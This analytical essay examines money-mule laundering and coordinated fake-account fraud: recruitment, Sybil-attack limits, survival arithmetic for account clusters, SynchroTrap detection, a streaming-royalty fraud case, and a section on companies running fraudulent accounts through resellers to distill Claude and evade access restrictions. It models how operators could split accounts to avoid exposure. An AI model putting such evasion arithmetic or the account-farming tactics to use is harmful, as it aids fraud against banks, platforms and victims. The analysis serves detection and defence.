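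That evidence dates from before 2020, and criminals can now also use the guarantee marketplaces. But FATF still finds criminals buying accounts at crypto exchanges, which they would not need to do if they could cash out without passing an identity check. For these crimes, the shortage may have moved from bank accounts to exchange accounts, and its size today is uncertain.

### How many mules recruiters can find

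If mules are the bottleneck, a gang should put its best people on recruitment, and at least one gang did. Maksim Yakubets, whom US prosecutors accuse of leading the Russian group Evil Corp, mainly recruited and managed a continuous supply of mules, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2019). The group stole roughly $100 million over about a decade, which would take more than 10,000 mules if each moved a little under $10,000.

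Krebs read the gang's messages to its recruits for several years. New mules did menial tasks for days or weeks before they received any money, and he took this to be a way of weeding out unreliable ones. If a mule turned up late, the gang could lose the whole transfer. It therefore needed people who would follow instructions on a particular morning, and they are harder to find than people with bank accounts.

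Recruiters in the Netherlands have used a different method, relying on people they knew from their neighbourhoods, schools or sports clubs. Leukfeldt and Kleemans (2019), in *Cybercrime, money mules and situational crime prevention*, found this in 13 of 14 Dutch police investigations from 2004 to 2014 into phishing and malware networks, which often used hundreds of mules each. A network that grows this way is limited by how many people its members know, and hundreds of mules may be close to the most that contacts in one town can supply.

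The same files are also evidence against a fixed supply of mules. Of the 112 mules who admitted helping, seven had offered their services without being asked, and 31 just wanted easy money. Others refused at first but gave in after repeated requests. A recruiter who visibly pays well seems to attract people he has never approached, although the police questioned only some of the mules, and suspects have reasons to distort their answers.

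Social media then gave recruiters access to strangers. Bekkers, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2022), in *Understanding cybercrime involvement*, placed mock recruitment advertisements on Instagram with a potential audience of 120,000 Dutch users aged 18 to 25. They all offered money for the use of a bank card. One version promised a few thousand euros, another said that others had done it before, and a third said that it was completely legal. Anyone who clicked reached a page explaining that this was an awareness campaign.

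Up to 3% of users responded, and the promises of wealth and of legality drew the most responses. Clicking on an advertisement doesn't commit anyone to anything, and most of these people might have backed out when a stranger asked for their card. But at a 3% response rate, if only 1% of those who clicked had gone through with it, an advertisement shown to 100,000 people would have produced 30 accounts, and the recruiter could have run it again the next week.

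In a survey of more than 3,000 Dutch people aged 16 to 25, *Money Mules and Cybercrime Involvement Mechanisms* found that recruiters had approached almost 10%. *Recruiting co-offenders for financial cybercrime* reports that networks look for helpers on Telegram and Snapchat as well as in person, and that some helpers approach the networks themselves. VU Amsterdam's *How youth become money mules* (2025) still calls mules a crucial link in cybercrime.

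Geography limits the supply less than it once did. Leukfeldt and colleagues argue that thieves need mules in the victim's own country, because banks notice and stop unusual foreign transfers. A researcher at the security company RSA told eWeek, in *Inside Cyber-Crime Money Mule Operations*, that Europe's single payment area had made this unnecessary, since a transfer from Germany to Latvia now counts as domestic. The Dutch bank's records support both claims, since 89% of the mules in phishing cases had Dutch accounts but 62.5% of those in malware cases had foreign ones. Geography may therefore still confine a local gang to mules in its own city, even though international gangs recruit across a continent.

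Florêncio and Herley argue that finding usable accounts takes more work than stealing passwords, and this part of their argument holds up best. Their image of a narrow pipe fits the later research less well, because the supply of mules grows when recruiters advertise, pay more or search more widely. Each additional account still involves fees, effort and risk. Florêncio and Herley concluded that making recruitment harder was the only effective way to reduce online fraud, but by their own reasoning, a bank can also reduce it by lowering the amount each mule can send.

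Per-account limits evidently hinder some criminals. Leukfeldt and colleagues describe networks that recruited bank employees to raise the withdrawal and credit limits on mules' accounts, so that they needed fewer mules. Recruiting a bank employee is risky because the employee can be caught and can identify the recruiters. The networks would have had little reason to take that risk if more accounts had been easy to get.

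## The view that running accounts together gives them away

On the exposure view, many small accounts don't add up to one large one mainly because each extra account could lead a bank to the rest. A gang that manages with fewer accounts may therefore be safer. A person or an AI system has to direct all the accounts, which leaves them with something in common. They may log in from the same device or internet address, pay the same people, move money in the same hour, or serve a purpose that unrelated customers would be unlikely to share.

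The number of possible links between accounts grows faster than the number of accounts. Ten accounts make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950 and 500 make 124,750. Suppose each pair has one chance in 100,000 of sharing something a bank notices, independently of the other pairs. The chance of at least one link is then about 0.05% with ten accounts, 5% with 100 and 71% with 500. Real pairs are not independent, since an operator who uses one phone for everything links all the accounts at once. But a habit that is unlikely to expose a small operation can still become a serious risk as the operation grows.

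### Why identity checks cannot settle the matter

Computer scientists met this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers store files or do calculations for each other without a central manager. A user might keep copies of a file on five other computers in case one fails or is hostile. If the five are one machine under five names, the extra copies give no protection. John Douceur named the problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and asked when a network can rule it out.

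His answer was almost never, unless the network has a trusted authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different participant. Without one, a participant can test newcomers itself or take the word of those it has already accepted. A test has to be something that one computer could not do twice at once, such as solving a puzzle that takes all its power for a minute. Douceur proved four limits on what such checks can achieve:

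- An attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as 50 participants, because the test has to be easy enough for the weakest to pass.
- If the tests happen at different times, one attacker can pass as any number of participants by using the same computer for each test in turn.
- If a newcomer needs ten accepted identities to vouch for it, ten dishonest participants can admit as many false identities as they like. A smaller group can do the same if it has enough computing power to create the missing vouchers.
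- If honest participants don't coordinate the times of their tests, even the weakest attacker can present a different name to each group of ten. In a network of 1,000 honest participants, that gives it 100 identities.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that half of the later papers on the problem either recommended a trusted authority or offered no solution. It adds that an authority only helps if it gives each participant exactly one identity, and that Douceur did not explain how the authority could ensure this.

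Banks are better off than Douceur's network because they can check government-issued identity documents. But a passport identifies only the person who opened an account, and when that person is a recruited mule, someone else directs the account.

Some checks also depend on an authority that never agreed to help tell identities apart. Douceur's example is a storage network that distinguished computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the body that allocates those addresses. A service that treats each email address as a separate customer relies on email providers in the same way, and they have little reason to limit each person to one address.

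A period of good behaviour does not prove much either. Yu (2008) points out in *SybilGuard* that false identities can behave well at first and attack later, and that the damage may far exceed anything they contributed. People who hold the exposure view therefore rely less on checking each account and more on what the accounts do together.

### The arithmetic of a shared fate

Suppose that each account has a 1% chance of detection during some period, and that detecting one exposes the whole cluster. The cluster escapes only if every account does. If the chances are independent, the probability for *n* accounts is

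*(1 − 0.01)^n*

This is 37% with 100 accounts and under 1% with 500. Florêncio and Herley applied the same formula to small transfers, where using separate receiving accounts protected most of the thief's money. On the exposure view, accounts under common control are not separate in this sense.

The operator can divide them into groups that have nothing in common, so that a detection exposes only one group. For 500 accounts, the results are:

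| Separate groups | Accounts in each | Chance that a given group escapes | Expected accounts left |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 500 | 0.7% | 3 |
| 5 | 100 | 37% | 183 |
| 10 | 50 | 61% | 303 |
| 50 | 10 | 90% | 452 |
| 500 | 1 | 99% | 495 |

Most of the benefit of splitting accounts into separate groups comes from the first few splits, but each group needs its own equipment, recruiters and manager. The manager will want a share and can steal or inform. The operator also can no longer move money between groups when one has spare capacity. If all the money ends up with the same person, that still links the groups.

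Over time, the assumption of a shared fate has a more surprising consequence. Let each account move $2,000 a day and run a 1% risk of detection per day. An account on its own lasts 100 days on average and moves $200,000. A cluster of 100 moves $200,000 a day, but it runs 100 times the risk and lasts about one day, so it also moves about $200,000. In general,

*expected total per cluster = (n × daily amount) × 1 / (n × daily risk) = daily amount / daily risk*

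A larger cluster of accounts delivers money sooner, but on average it doesn't deliver more before a bank finds the cluster.

The operator can of course start again with new accounts, and the supply of those then matters a great deal. Take the hypothetical operator from earlier, who gains ten accounts a day, and keep the 1% daily risk. Accounts that stand alone last 100 days, so he can keep 1,000 of them in use. In groups of ten they last ten days, and he can keep 100. In a single cluster of *n* accounts they last 100/*n* days, which gives

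*n = 10 × 100 / n, and so n ≈ 32*

To double those 32 accounts, he would need 40 new ones a day, four times as many. If this strong form of the exposure view is right, the money delivered per day grows only with the square root of the supply of accounts, so a shortage of accounts hurts a large operator much more than a small one.

All of this depends on how often detecting one account leads to the others. If only half of detections do, a cluster of 100 accounts has a 61% chance of avoiding exposure instead of 37%. In the British review that Neopay summarised, firms were less active beyond the first mule account, so the true share for banks could be well below half.

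### How SynchroTrap finds a group

Facebook tried to routinely expose accounts that were run together. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) described SynchroTrap, a system that looks for accounts that repeatedly do the same things at about the same time. The researchers had noticed 450 accounts that uploaded diet pill advertisements over a week while switching among a few internet addresses. Uploads from 450 ordinary users came from many more addresses and were much more scattered in time.

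They suggest that attackers act together because it saves money. Machines cost money to rent, and hijacked ones may stop working at any time. Customers who buy fake likes also want a certain number by a certain date. Mule recruiters worked to a deadline too, because they had to move the money before the transfer was reversed.

SynchroTrap works in six steps:

1. It sorts actions by type, so that it compares logins with logins and photo uploads with photo uploads.
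2. For each action, it records the account, the time and one further item, such as the internet address it came from or the page it concerned.
3. It counts actions by two accounts as a match if this item is the same and the times are close enough, for example within an hour.
4. For each pair of accounts, it divides the number of matched actions by the number of different actions the two took between them. If each account liked ten pages and eight of the likes match, the score is 8/12, or 0.67.
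5. It links each pair with a score above a chosen threshold and treats every connected group as a cluster. Two accounts can end up in the same cluster without resembling each other, if a chain of similar accounts connects them.
6. It discards small clusters. Facebook's security team set the minimum at 200 accounts, because nearly all the accounts in larger clusters turned out to be malicious.

The system does not check whether an account looks suspicious by itself. In August 2013, it found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts across five uses on Facebook and Instagram. Security specialists inspected random samples and confirmed that at least 99% of the sampled accounts were malicious in every use. Facebook's other defences had missed about 1.9 million of the accounts the system found, although Facebook had no other dedicated defence for two of the five uses.

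If 1% of the two million were innocent, that would be about 20,000 people, or one for every 30,000 who used Facebook on a typical day, which is a very low false alarm rate. But the samples came only from accounts SynchroTrap had flagged, so they don't show how many clusters it missed.

By the time Facebook caught them, the 730,000 accounts promoting pages had taken 357 million actions, nearly 500 each. Facebook could cancel these actions afterwards, which limited what the attackers' customers got for their money. It also sent the accounts challenges, such as puzzles meant to stop automated programs. Some accounts passed and resumed their activity, and between 5% and 15% of the accounts put to each use were caught twice.

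Cao and colleagues also argue that SynchroTrap limits an attacker's total activity, however many accounts they control. Facebook already limited what each account could do per hour, but that alone doesn't limit the total. Under SynchroTrap, accounts that act on the same page or from the same address need different schedules to avoid detection. With four time slots, at most six accounts can have schedules that don't contain one another, because there are six ways to choose two of the four slots. For *w* slots, the maximum is the number of ways to choose half of them.

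This would refute the multiplication view in principle, but the ceiling is too high to matter in practice. A week has 168 hourly slots, for which the formula allows about 2 × 10^49 accounts. Cao and colleagues have a better argument, which is practical. An attacker who spreads the same actions over more time or more addresses pays more and earns less, whether or not he reaches the ceiling.

Other services also began to judge accounts in groups. LinkedIn grouped accounts that shared characteristics and scored each group as benign or malicious, according to @Scale's *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (2016). *EVILCOHORT* (2015) partly answers Yu's point, because it identified accounts run by botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, even when the accounts posted nothing malicious.

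### The accounts that copied Claude

A more recent method looks for a shared purpose as well as shared equipment. Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, used it on accounts that were collecting Claude's answers to train competing models. Training one model on the output of a stronger one is called distillation, and AI companies often do it with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies:

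| Company | Exchanges | What linked the accounts or identified the company |
|---|---:|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods; technical data in the requests led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Technical data in the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Technical data and infrastructure; the timing matched its published product plans |

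Anthropic also compared internet addresses and, in some cases, got confirmation from other companies that had seen the same behaviour on their own systems.

The prompts also linked the accounts. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but Anthropic saw variations of such a request arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. An operator can change devices, addresses and payment cards much more easily than what its prompts ask for, because a company that wants thousands of examples of one skill has to request them.

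The average is about 670 exchanges per account, but use varied widely. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each. Anthropic says Moonshot's mix of account types made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. As with FinCEN's students, a modest number of heavily used accounts handled a large share of the activity.

Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so these companies needed other people's access to use Claude at all, not just to get around limits. They bought it from resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One reseller had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

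The simple survival formula cannot describe a network like that. If detecting one account exposed all 20,000, the network would have an even chance of escaping only if each account's risk of detection were below 0.0035%. Anthropic was evidently banning accounts while the rest kept working, so a single detection did not expose the whole network. The evidence against these operators seems to have come from patterns across many accounts, which become clearer as the volume grows.

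Detection took a lot of volume, however. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which means many of its accounts must still have been working. Anthropic doesn't report how long any campaign ran before it noticed, or how many exchanges came afterwards. Closing the accounts doesn't recover the answers they already collected.

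### Ten thousand listeners with one payee

Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, used automated accounts to play songs he owned on services such as Spotify and Apple Music. The services pay a percentage of their revenue into royalty pools and divide it according to plays, so each false play took money from other musicians. US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), the indictment, quotes an email in which he worked out his income in October 2017:

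*1,040 accounts × 636 plays a day × $0.005 = $3,307 a day*

That is $3.18 a day per account, or about $1.2 million a year for all of them. Prosecutors alleged that he later had as many as 10,000 active accounts. He bought email addresses in bulk and paid people in the United States and abroad to sign up. At his 2017 rate, 10,000 accounts would have earned $11.6 million a year. In February 2024 he boasted of earning $12 million in royalties since 2019, or in about five years. He may have had far fewer accounts for most of that time, or earned less from each play, but his royalties did not grow in proportion to his peak number of accounts.

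Smith was limited by songs as well as accounts, because services and distributors watched for songs with unusual numbers of plays. He wrote in 2019, "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down." He needed more songs much as a launderer needs more accounts, and an AI music company supplied him with hundreds of thousands of songs.

A billion plays spread over tens of thousands of songs comes to more than 10,000 plays per song, not the couple that the indictment suggests. Spreading the plays made each song less conspicuous, but the total remained huge. Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, family plans on YouTube Music played Smith's songs 80.9 million times in April 2023 and Taylor Swift's entire catalogue 9.3 million times.

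Several companies had suspected Smith long before that. In March 2018, a distributor told him that one of his songs fitted the pattern of streaming abuse. In October, after reports from several services, it told him it planned to remove all his releases. In March 2019, one of the streaming services concluded that he had committed fraud, took down music and withheld money. He denied everything and carried on elsewhere. He reported 88 million plays of the AI songs in June 2019 and claimed more than four billion by February 2024. By his own figures, about 98% of the plays came after those three warnings.

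The organisation that collects certain songwriting royalties from US streaming services stopped paying him in the spring of 2023, and prosecutors charged him in September 2024. It is not clear from the indictment what first exposed the accounts, but he ran them from his home, paid for them with cards from one financial service, and used them all to play music that earned him royalties. He could give the accounts false names and hide their locations, but the royalties still had to reach him. The early warnings concerned his songs and releases, which suggests that companies noticed the plays on his music before they knew which accounts made them.

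Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. He agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, as Stereogum reported, less than the $10 million or more in the indictment. The US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) announced his 18-month sentence on 6 October. Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026).

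### From online services to banks

Supporters of the exposure view can point out that both operations were discovered through things their operators needed. The AI companies needed particular kinds of answers, and Smith needed to be paid. Supporters of the multiplication view can reply that 16 million exchanges and at least $8 million are a good return, even if the accounts were bound to be found eventually. Both views can be right, because exposure may limit how long a cluster of accounts lasts without limiting how much it obtains before then. That may be enough for an operator who only needs to succeed for a few years.

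The cases also make detection look more reliable than it is, because we know only about the operators who were detected. An operator whose 500 accounts nobody connected would not appear in an indictment or a company's announcement.

A bank has some advantages over these services. Smith could open an account with a purchased email address and a false name, and each account earned him a little over $1,000 a year. A mule account can pass on several times that in days, so a bank has reason to spend more on checking it, and customers will put up with more questions. Bank records also include the account that receives each payment. If 50 mules pay the same person, the bank can see this in its records, and banks have their own models for tracing such flows.

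On the other hand, SynchroTrap could compare every action on Facebook because Facebook held all the records. A mule operator can use accounts at 20 banks, and each bank sees only its own part of the cluster. Mules are also real people with their own phones, homes and ordinary spending, so they share less equipment than Smith's accounts did. Their common link may be a recruiter whom no bank can see. The hypothetical operator's 40 live accounts would fall far below Facebook's minimum of 200 even if they were all at one bank. Mule groups that small are harder to distinguish from a family that shares a home, or colleagues whom one employer pays on the same day.

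Mistakes also do more harm at a bank than at Facebook. Facebook could ask the user of a suspicious account to solve a puzzle, which took an innocent person a minute. A customer whose bank freezes her account may be unable to pay her rent, so a bank needs stronger evidence before it acts on a resemblance between accounts.

It also has less time to collect that evidence. SynchroTrap compared accounts daily and usually grouped them once a week, which took up to 15 hours. A mule account that lasts four days could be empty before the weekly grouping began. The result would still be useful against an operator who sends the next batch of mules' money to the same payee. A week's delay would hardly matter for a network like the electronics buyers, who kept their accounts for years.

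## How much money one mule account carries, and for how long

The multiplication and scarcity views first disagree about how much money each account can move. If an account passes on $100,000 before a bank closes it, an operator can move tens of millions of dollars with a few hundred accounts. If it passes on less than $1,000, even a recruiter with thousands of mules will struggle to move that much. Investigators have reported cases at both ends of this range.

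### From $670 a mule to $100,000 an account

The lowest average, about $670 per mule, comes from an organisation called Your Mule Cashout, whose leader, Oleg Korniev, pleaded guilty in a US court in October 2026. *Leader of vast money mule operation that laundered cybercriminal proceeds pleads guilty* (Reddick, 2026) reports that the organisation recruited more than 15,000 unwitting mules in the United States and four other countries from 2007 to 2014. It laundered at least $10 million that hackers had taken from 750 US bank accounts. The mules had answered job advertisements from fake companies, taken an employment test and handed over their bank details. WSOC-TV found the same two totals in court records when a judge sentenced four other members.

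The highest averages per account come from two police investigations in 2026. Police in Nagpur, India, traced more than Rs 100 crore (1 billion rupees) to 104 rented accounts, according to The Hitavada's *Mule account racket Rs 100 crore trail leads to global online fraud* (2026). That is about 9.6 million rupees, or roughly $100,000, per account.

Spanish police broke up a group that they accuse of taking €140 million through investment scams and business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to divert a company's payments. SC Media's *Spanish police dismantle €140 million investment fraud and BEC cybercrime ring* (2026) reports that the group used at least 800 bank accounts and 120 business accounts, and that investigators confirmed that €94 million flowed through the network. That averages about €102,000 per account if the business accounts are in addition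 to the 800. Investigators also linked €61 million to email fraud in 2024. The €94 million and €61 million add up to more than €140 million, so these figures must overlap or measure different things.

Three other cases fall in between. Aman Sharma (2026), in *Indore Police Arrest 122 Mule Account Holders In ₹12 Crore Cyber Fraud*, describes 70 separate cases in another Indian city. Mid-Day's *Mule account racket used in cyber fraud busted* (2026) covers a smaller network that police in Khar, Mumbai, traced through 42 complaints. Eurojust (2025), the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, announced action against a Romanian group that sent hundreds of recruits to Britain to open accounts.

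The dollar averages below use 95 rupees to the dollar and $1.14 to the euro.

| Case | Period | Accounts or people | Reported sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Your Mule Cashout | 2007–2014 | over 15,000 mules | at least $10 million | $670 per mule |
| Romanian group in Britain | from 2018 | hundreds of mules | at least €3 million | $3,400–$17,000 per mule, for 1,000 to 200 mules |
| Indore | January–November 2026 | 122 holders | over Rs 12 crore | $10,000 per holder |
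| Khar | 2026 investigation | 22 accounts | Rs 7.42 crore | $36,000 per account |
| Nagpur | 2026 investigation | 104 accounts | over Rs 100 crore | $101,000 per account |
| Spain | 2026 investigation | about 920 accounts | €94 million | $116,000 per account |

Some individuals have moved far more than any of these averages. US Department of Justice's *Ohio Man Pleads Guilty to Laundering Health Care Fraud Proceeds* (2026) describes a man who laundered about $3.4 million through several regional banks. *Estonian Money Mule Pleads Guilty in $3 Million Medicare Fraud Laundering Scheme* (McClallen, 2026) reports a similar sum, but that is the total for the scheme the man took part in. People who move this much need not be professionals. The mule in US Department of Justice's *Former Department of Defense Employee Pleads Guilty to Laundering Millions of Dollars* was first a victim of the romance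 fraud he later helped.

### Why the averages differ so much

The Nagpur average is about 150 times the average in Your Mule Cashout. Most of this gap probably comes from differences in what investigators counted, and only part from a real difference in how much an account can carry.

Many recruits never receive any money. Your Mule Cashout had 20 mules for every hacked account. If each working mule had handled a single transfer of slightly less than $10,000, as Krebs found was common among gangs of that period, about 1,000 mules could have moved the whole $10 million. The other 14,000 could have passed the employment test and never received a transfer.

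Europol's annual operations against mules support this explanation. In each European Money Mule Action (EMMA), police forces and banks spend between a week and a few months identifying mules and the payments they handled. The 2017 results come from *159 arrests and 766 money mules identified in global action week*, published by AEB, the Spanish banking association. The 2018 results come from the European Banking Federation's *Over 1500 money mules identified in worldwide money laundering sting*. The federation also announced the 2020 results, and its *EMMA 7 press release* (2021) gives those for 2021. The last two rows come from Europol's *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022) and OCCRP's *Global Operation Targets Money Mules* (2023).

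| Year | Mules identified | Transactions | Sum | Sum per transaction |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 2017 | 766 | 1,719 | almost €31 million lost | €18,000 |
| 2018 | 1,504 | 26,376 | €36.1 million prevented | €1,400 |
| 2020 | 4,031 | 4,942 | €33.5 million prevented | €6,800 |
| 2021 | 18,351 | 7,000 | €67.5 million prevented | €9,600 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 4,089 | €17.5 million intercepted | €4,300 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 10,736 | over €100 million lost | €9,300 |

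In 2021, police identified far more mules than transactions. Even if all 7,000 transactions went from one mule to another, at least 4,351 mules took part in none of them. Banks may have missed some of these mules' payments, but it is at least as likely that the mules were recruits who had not yet done anything.

The sum per transaction is also well above $670, the average per mule for Your Mule Cashout, in every year. A mule who handled even one typical payment would have carried more than that average, so most of Your Mule Cashout's recruits probably carried nothing. The EMMA totals don't show how much each account carried, because in most years they include money that never got through.

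The averages for the Indian cases may instead be too high. The Nagpur police counted transactions, so their total may include money both entering and leaving the accounts. If it does, only about Rs 50 crore came in. If the gang also passed each payment through two of its own accounts, victims lost about Rs 25 crore, or an average of about $25,000 for each of the 104 accounts.

The total for a mule account can depend heavily on whether it counts all transactions or only the money in victims' complaints. Somendra Sharma (2026), in *Mumbai Cyber Police Launch Probe Into Suspicious Mule Account*, reports that one account near the city of Nanded recorded transactions of Rs 26.89 lakh (2.689 million rupees, or about $28,000) in ten days, but police connected only Rs 9.51 lakh, or 35%, to complaints. The rest could be money from victims who never complained, lawful payments, or the same money counted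 again as it left the account. The Khar total comes from complaints and the Nagpur total from transactions, so the gap between those two cases could be much smaller than it appears in the table.

Complaints can also overstate how much money the accounts carried. The man whose complaint started the Khar investigation had paid Rs 4.08 lakh into several accounts. If police add up everything the 42 victims lost, the total may include money that went to accounts outside the 22.

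A gang that holds an account's card and telephone number can use the account every day, because it doesn't have to wait for the account holder. Your Mule Cashout, by contrast, had to rely on employees who believed their job was honest, and most of the money then went to Eastern Europe by Western Union or MoneyGram. In Nagpur, police found 209 SIM cards, 40 bank cards and 180 chequebooks in one rented room, and 236 more cards in other raids. The gang had to keep all this somewhere, and a tip about that room led police to the group.

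Instant transfers increase this advantage because an operator who controls the account can forward one payment within minutes and then receive the next.

Company accounts can carry even more, because a large payment to a company is less surprising than the same payment to a student. The Nagpur police seized company stamps, a card payment machine and business documents along with the bank cards. In Spain, the investigation began with signs of money laundering at 19 companies. Payments from business victims can also be very large, so a fraudster who gets a company to pay a false invoice may need only one account.

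Averages per account and per person also differ. Euronews' *Desarticulada en España una red que estafó 140 millones online* (2026) reports that 67 foreign front men were behind the Spanish group's 800 accounts, an average of about 12 accounts and €1.4 million of the €94 million each. In a smaller Spanish case, INCIBE's *Spanish National Police dismantle BEC fraud organisation* reports 64 arrests and more than €4 million in losses, or about €63,000 per arrest, but some of those arrested may have been organisers or recruiters.

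Most of these sums are minimums, because prosecutors charge what they can prove and police announce totals while they are still counting. The head of Nagpur's cyber police expects the sum there to rise. He may also find more accounts, given how many cards his officers seized, so the average per account could rise or fall. Official figures for one operation can also differ widely. Aleksandr Musienko ran mules for Eastern European hackers from 2009 to 2012. His indictment alleged at least $2.8 million, and at his sentencing the US government put the total at over $3 million. CyberScoop reports that he agreed to pay $98,751.64 in restitution, about 3% of that total.

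The $670 therefore fairly indicates how many people one organisation recruited for each dollar it moved, but it is a poor guide to how much a working mule can carry. For accounts that an operator uses, a range of $10,000 to $100,000 fits most cases better. This range supports the multiplication view more strongly than the headline figure for Your Mule Cashout does.

### A morning, a month or a winter

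The mules Krebs followed usually lasted for one job, but the Nanded account lasted much longer. Police saw a surge of suspicious transactions in it over four and a half months, from 17 November 2025 to 31 March 2026, before they froze it.

That account handled about $2,800 a day over its ten busy days. At that rate, an account would reach the Nagpur average in 36 days. The Nagpur accounts could therefore have been ordinary ones that nobody closed for about a month, rather than accounts with unusually high limits.

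The largest set of figures on how long mule accounts last comes from CYBERA, a company that sells information about them. Its software poses as a potential victim and gets scammers to reveal where they want the money sent. The company collected more than 16,000 accounts in 72 countries in the second half of 2025, according to Recorded Future's *The Money Mule Solution*, which promotes the service. Of the accounts that came up in more than one conversation, 28% were still active 30 days or more after the first sighting. One came up in 25 conversations between September and December.

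The 28% excludes accounts that came up only once, which may well have shorter lives, so it is not the share of all mule accounts that last a month. CYBERA may also underestimate how long an account lasts, because it measures from when it first sees the account, which may already have been in use for weeks. A scammer may also keep giving out an account number after the bank has frozen the account, which would make the account seem to last longer than it did. Still, the figure suggests that a substantial minority of accounts survive far longer than the four days in the earlier example, even after someone outside the bank has identified them.

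CYBERA found these long-lived accounts at large and small banks and in different regions. This matters for the scarcity view because an operator doesn't have to find one unusually careless bank. But he can't know in advance which accounts will last, and he may lose a victim's money when an account fails on the first day.

### What mules charge and what banks freeze

Mules' fees vary nearly as much as the amounts that pass through their accounts. Musienko promised his mules about 5% of each transfer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Ukrainian Man Extradited*. Police in Indore say only that many account holders received small payments or commissions. A 5% commission on the Indore average of $10,000 would be about $500.

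A buyer who wants the whole laundering service pays much more. The US Department of Justice's *Officials Announce International Operation Targeting Transnational Criminal Organization QQAAZZ* describes a group that advertised accounts to cybercriminals and, prosecutors alleged, laundered or tried to launder tens of millions of dollars from 2016. The group had dozens of shell companies and hundreds of company and personal accounts, and took a fee of up to 40 to 50%. To end up with $100 million after a 50% fee, a client would have to steal $200 million.

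Clients who give up half their money presumably can't easily get such accounts themselves, which is evidence for the scarcity view. But QQAAZZ's fee also covered moving the money through further accounts and sometimes converting it into cryptocurrency. FinCEN found that Chinese laundering networks charge low fees, which suggests that the price depends heavily on the seller and that an operator with the right contacts could keep most of what he steals.

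The share of money that banks stop is harder still to pin down:

| Case | What the share measures | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| Khaimov case, United States | Attempted theft that failed | about 80% |
| Korniev, Your Mule Cashout | Money he meant to launder but did not | 58% |
| EMMA, 2023 | Losses that police and banks prevented | 24–32% |
| Spain, July 2026 | Proceeds frozen, out of €94 million | 3% |
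| Black Axe cell, Spain | Money frozen in accounts, out of total losses | 2% |

In the first case, SecurityWeek reports that thieves tried to take more than $6 million and caused losses of over $1.2 million. The FBI identified more than 20 mules, so the losses average at most about $60,000 per mule. InternetUA's *Українець визнав вину у міжнародній схемі із відмивання коштів для кіберзлочинів* (2026), which cites US prosecutors, reports that Korniev admitted to laundering $7 million and intended to launder another $9.7 million.

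The 2023 operation prevented over €32 million in losses and found over €100 million in total losses. Prevented losses were 32% of the total if the €100 million includes them and 24% if it does not. The figure of €3 million frozen in the Spanish investigation comes from *Spanish National Police Dismantle €140 Million BEC and Investment Fraud Cybercrime Ring*, by the security company Rescana. The last row uses Europol figures summarized by the aggregator Particle News in *Spain Arrests 34 in Europol-Backed Sweep Targeting Black Axe Fraud Ring*. In that case, investigators froze €119,352 out of an estimated €5.9 million in losses.

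These shares measure different things, so they don't show a fall from 80% to 2% over the years. The first two include payments that failed before or soon after they reached a mule. The two Spanish figures cover only what was left when police acted, and leave out anything banks had already blocked. Those two figures show that an arrest at the end of a long investigation recovers very little, so nearly all the protection has to come from the banks while the accounts are in use.

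### Moving $100 million

By the delivery formula from the first section, moving $100 million would take about 150,000 mules at the average for Your Mule Cashout. It would take about 9,700 account holders at the Indore average, 2,800 accounts at the Khar average, and roughly 1,000 at the Nagpur average. The Spanish group's confirmed flow was slightly more than $100 million, through about 920 accounts.

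The 150,000 figure is the number of people to recruit, not the number of accounts to use. As with Evil Corp's $100 million, a little over 10,000 working mules could be enough, but an operator who used as small a share of his recruits as Your Mule Cashout apparently did would also have to recruit about 140,000 people he never used.

The 1,000 accounts are probably too few, because the operator doesn't receive all of the $100 million that enters them. If banks freeze 30% and mules keep 10% of the rest, the operator receives 63% and needs about 1,600 accounts to end up with $100 million. If each payment also has to go through three accounts in a row, the operator needs about 4,700.

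The number of accounts an operator needs depends on how long each one lasts. An account that can pass on $3,000 a day, close to the Nanded account's rate, passes on $12,000 if it lasts four days. If banks freeze 20% of that, $9,600 reaches cash-out. After paying a 10% commission, the operator keeps $8,640, so he needs about 11,600 such accounts to keep $100 million. The table repeats the calculation for other lifetimes and for a higher frozen share, assuming each payment goes through one account.

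| Lifetime | Share frozen | Accounts needed over a year | In use at once during the year | Accounts needed in a week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 day | 20% | 46,300 | 127 | 46,300 |
| 4 days | 20% | 11,600 | 127 | 11,600 |
| 30 days | 20% | 1,540 | 127 | 6,600 |
| 1 day | 60% | 92,600 | 254 | 92,600 |
| 4 days | 60% | 23,100 | 254 | 23,100 |
| 30 days | 60% | 3,090 | 254 | 13,200 |

Within these ranges, the number of accounts an operator needs over a year depends more on how long each one lasts than on the share of money banks freeze. If banks close accounts after one day instead of 30, he needs 30 times as many. If they freeze 60% of the money instead of 20%, he needs twice as many. A bank that notices an account sooner will both close it earlier and freeze more of the money, because less of it will have left.

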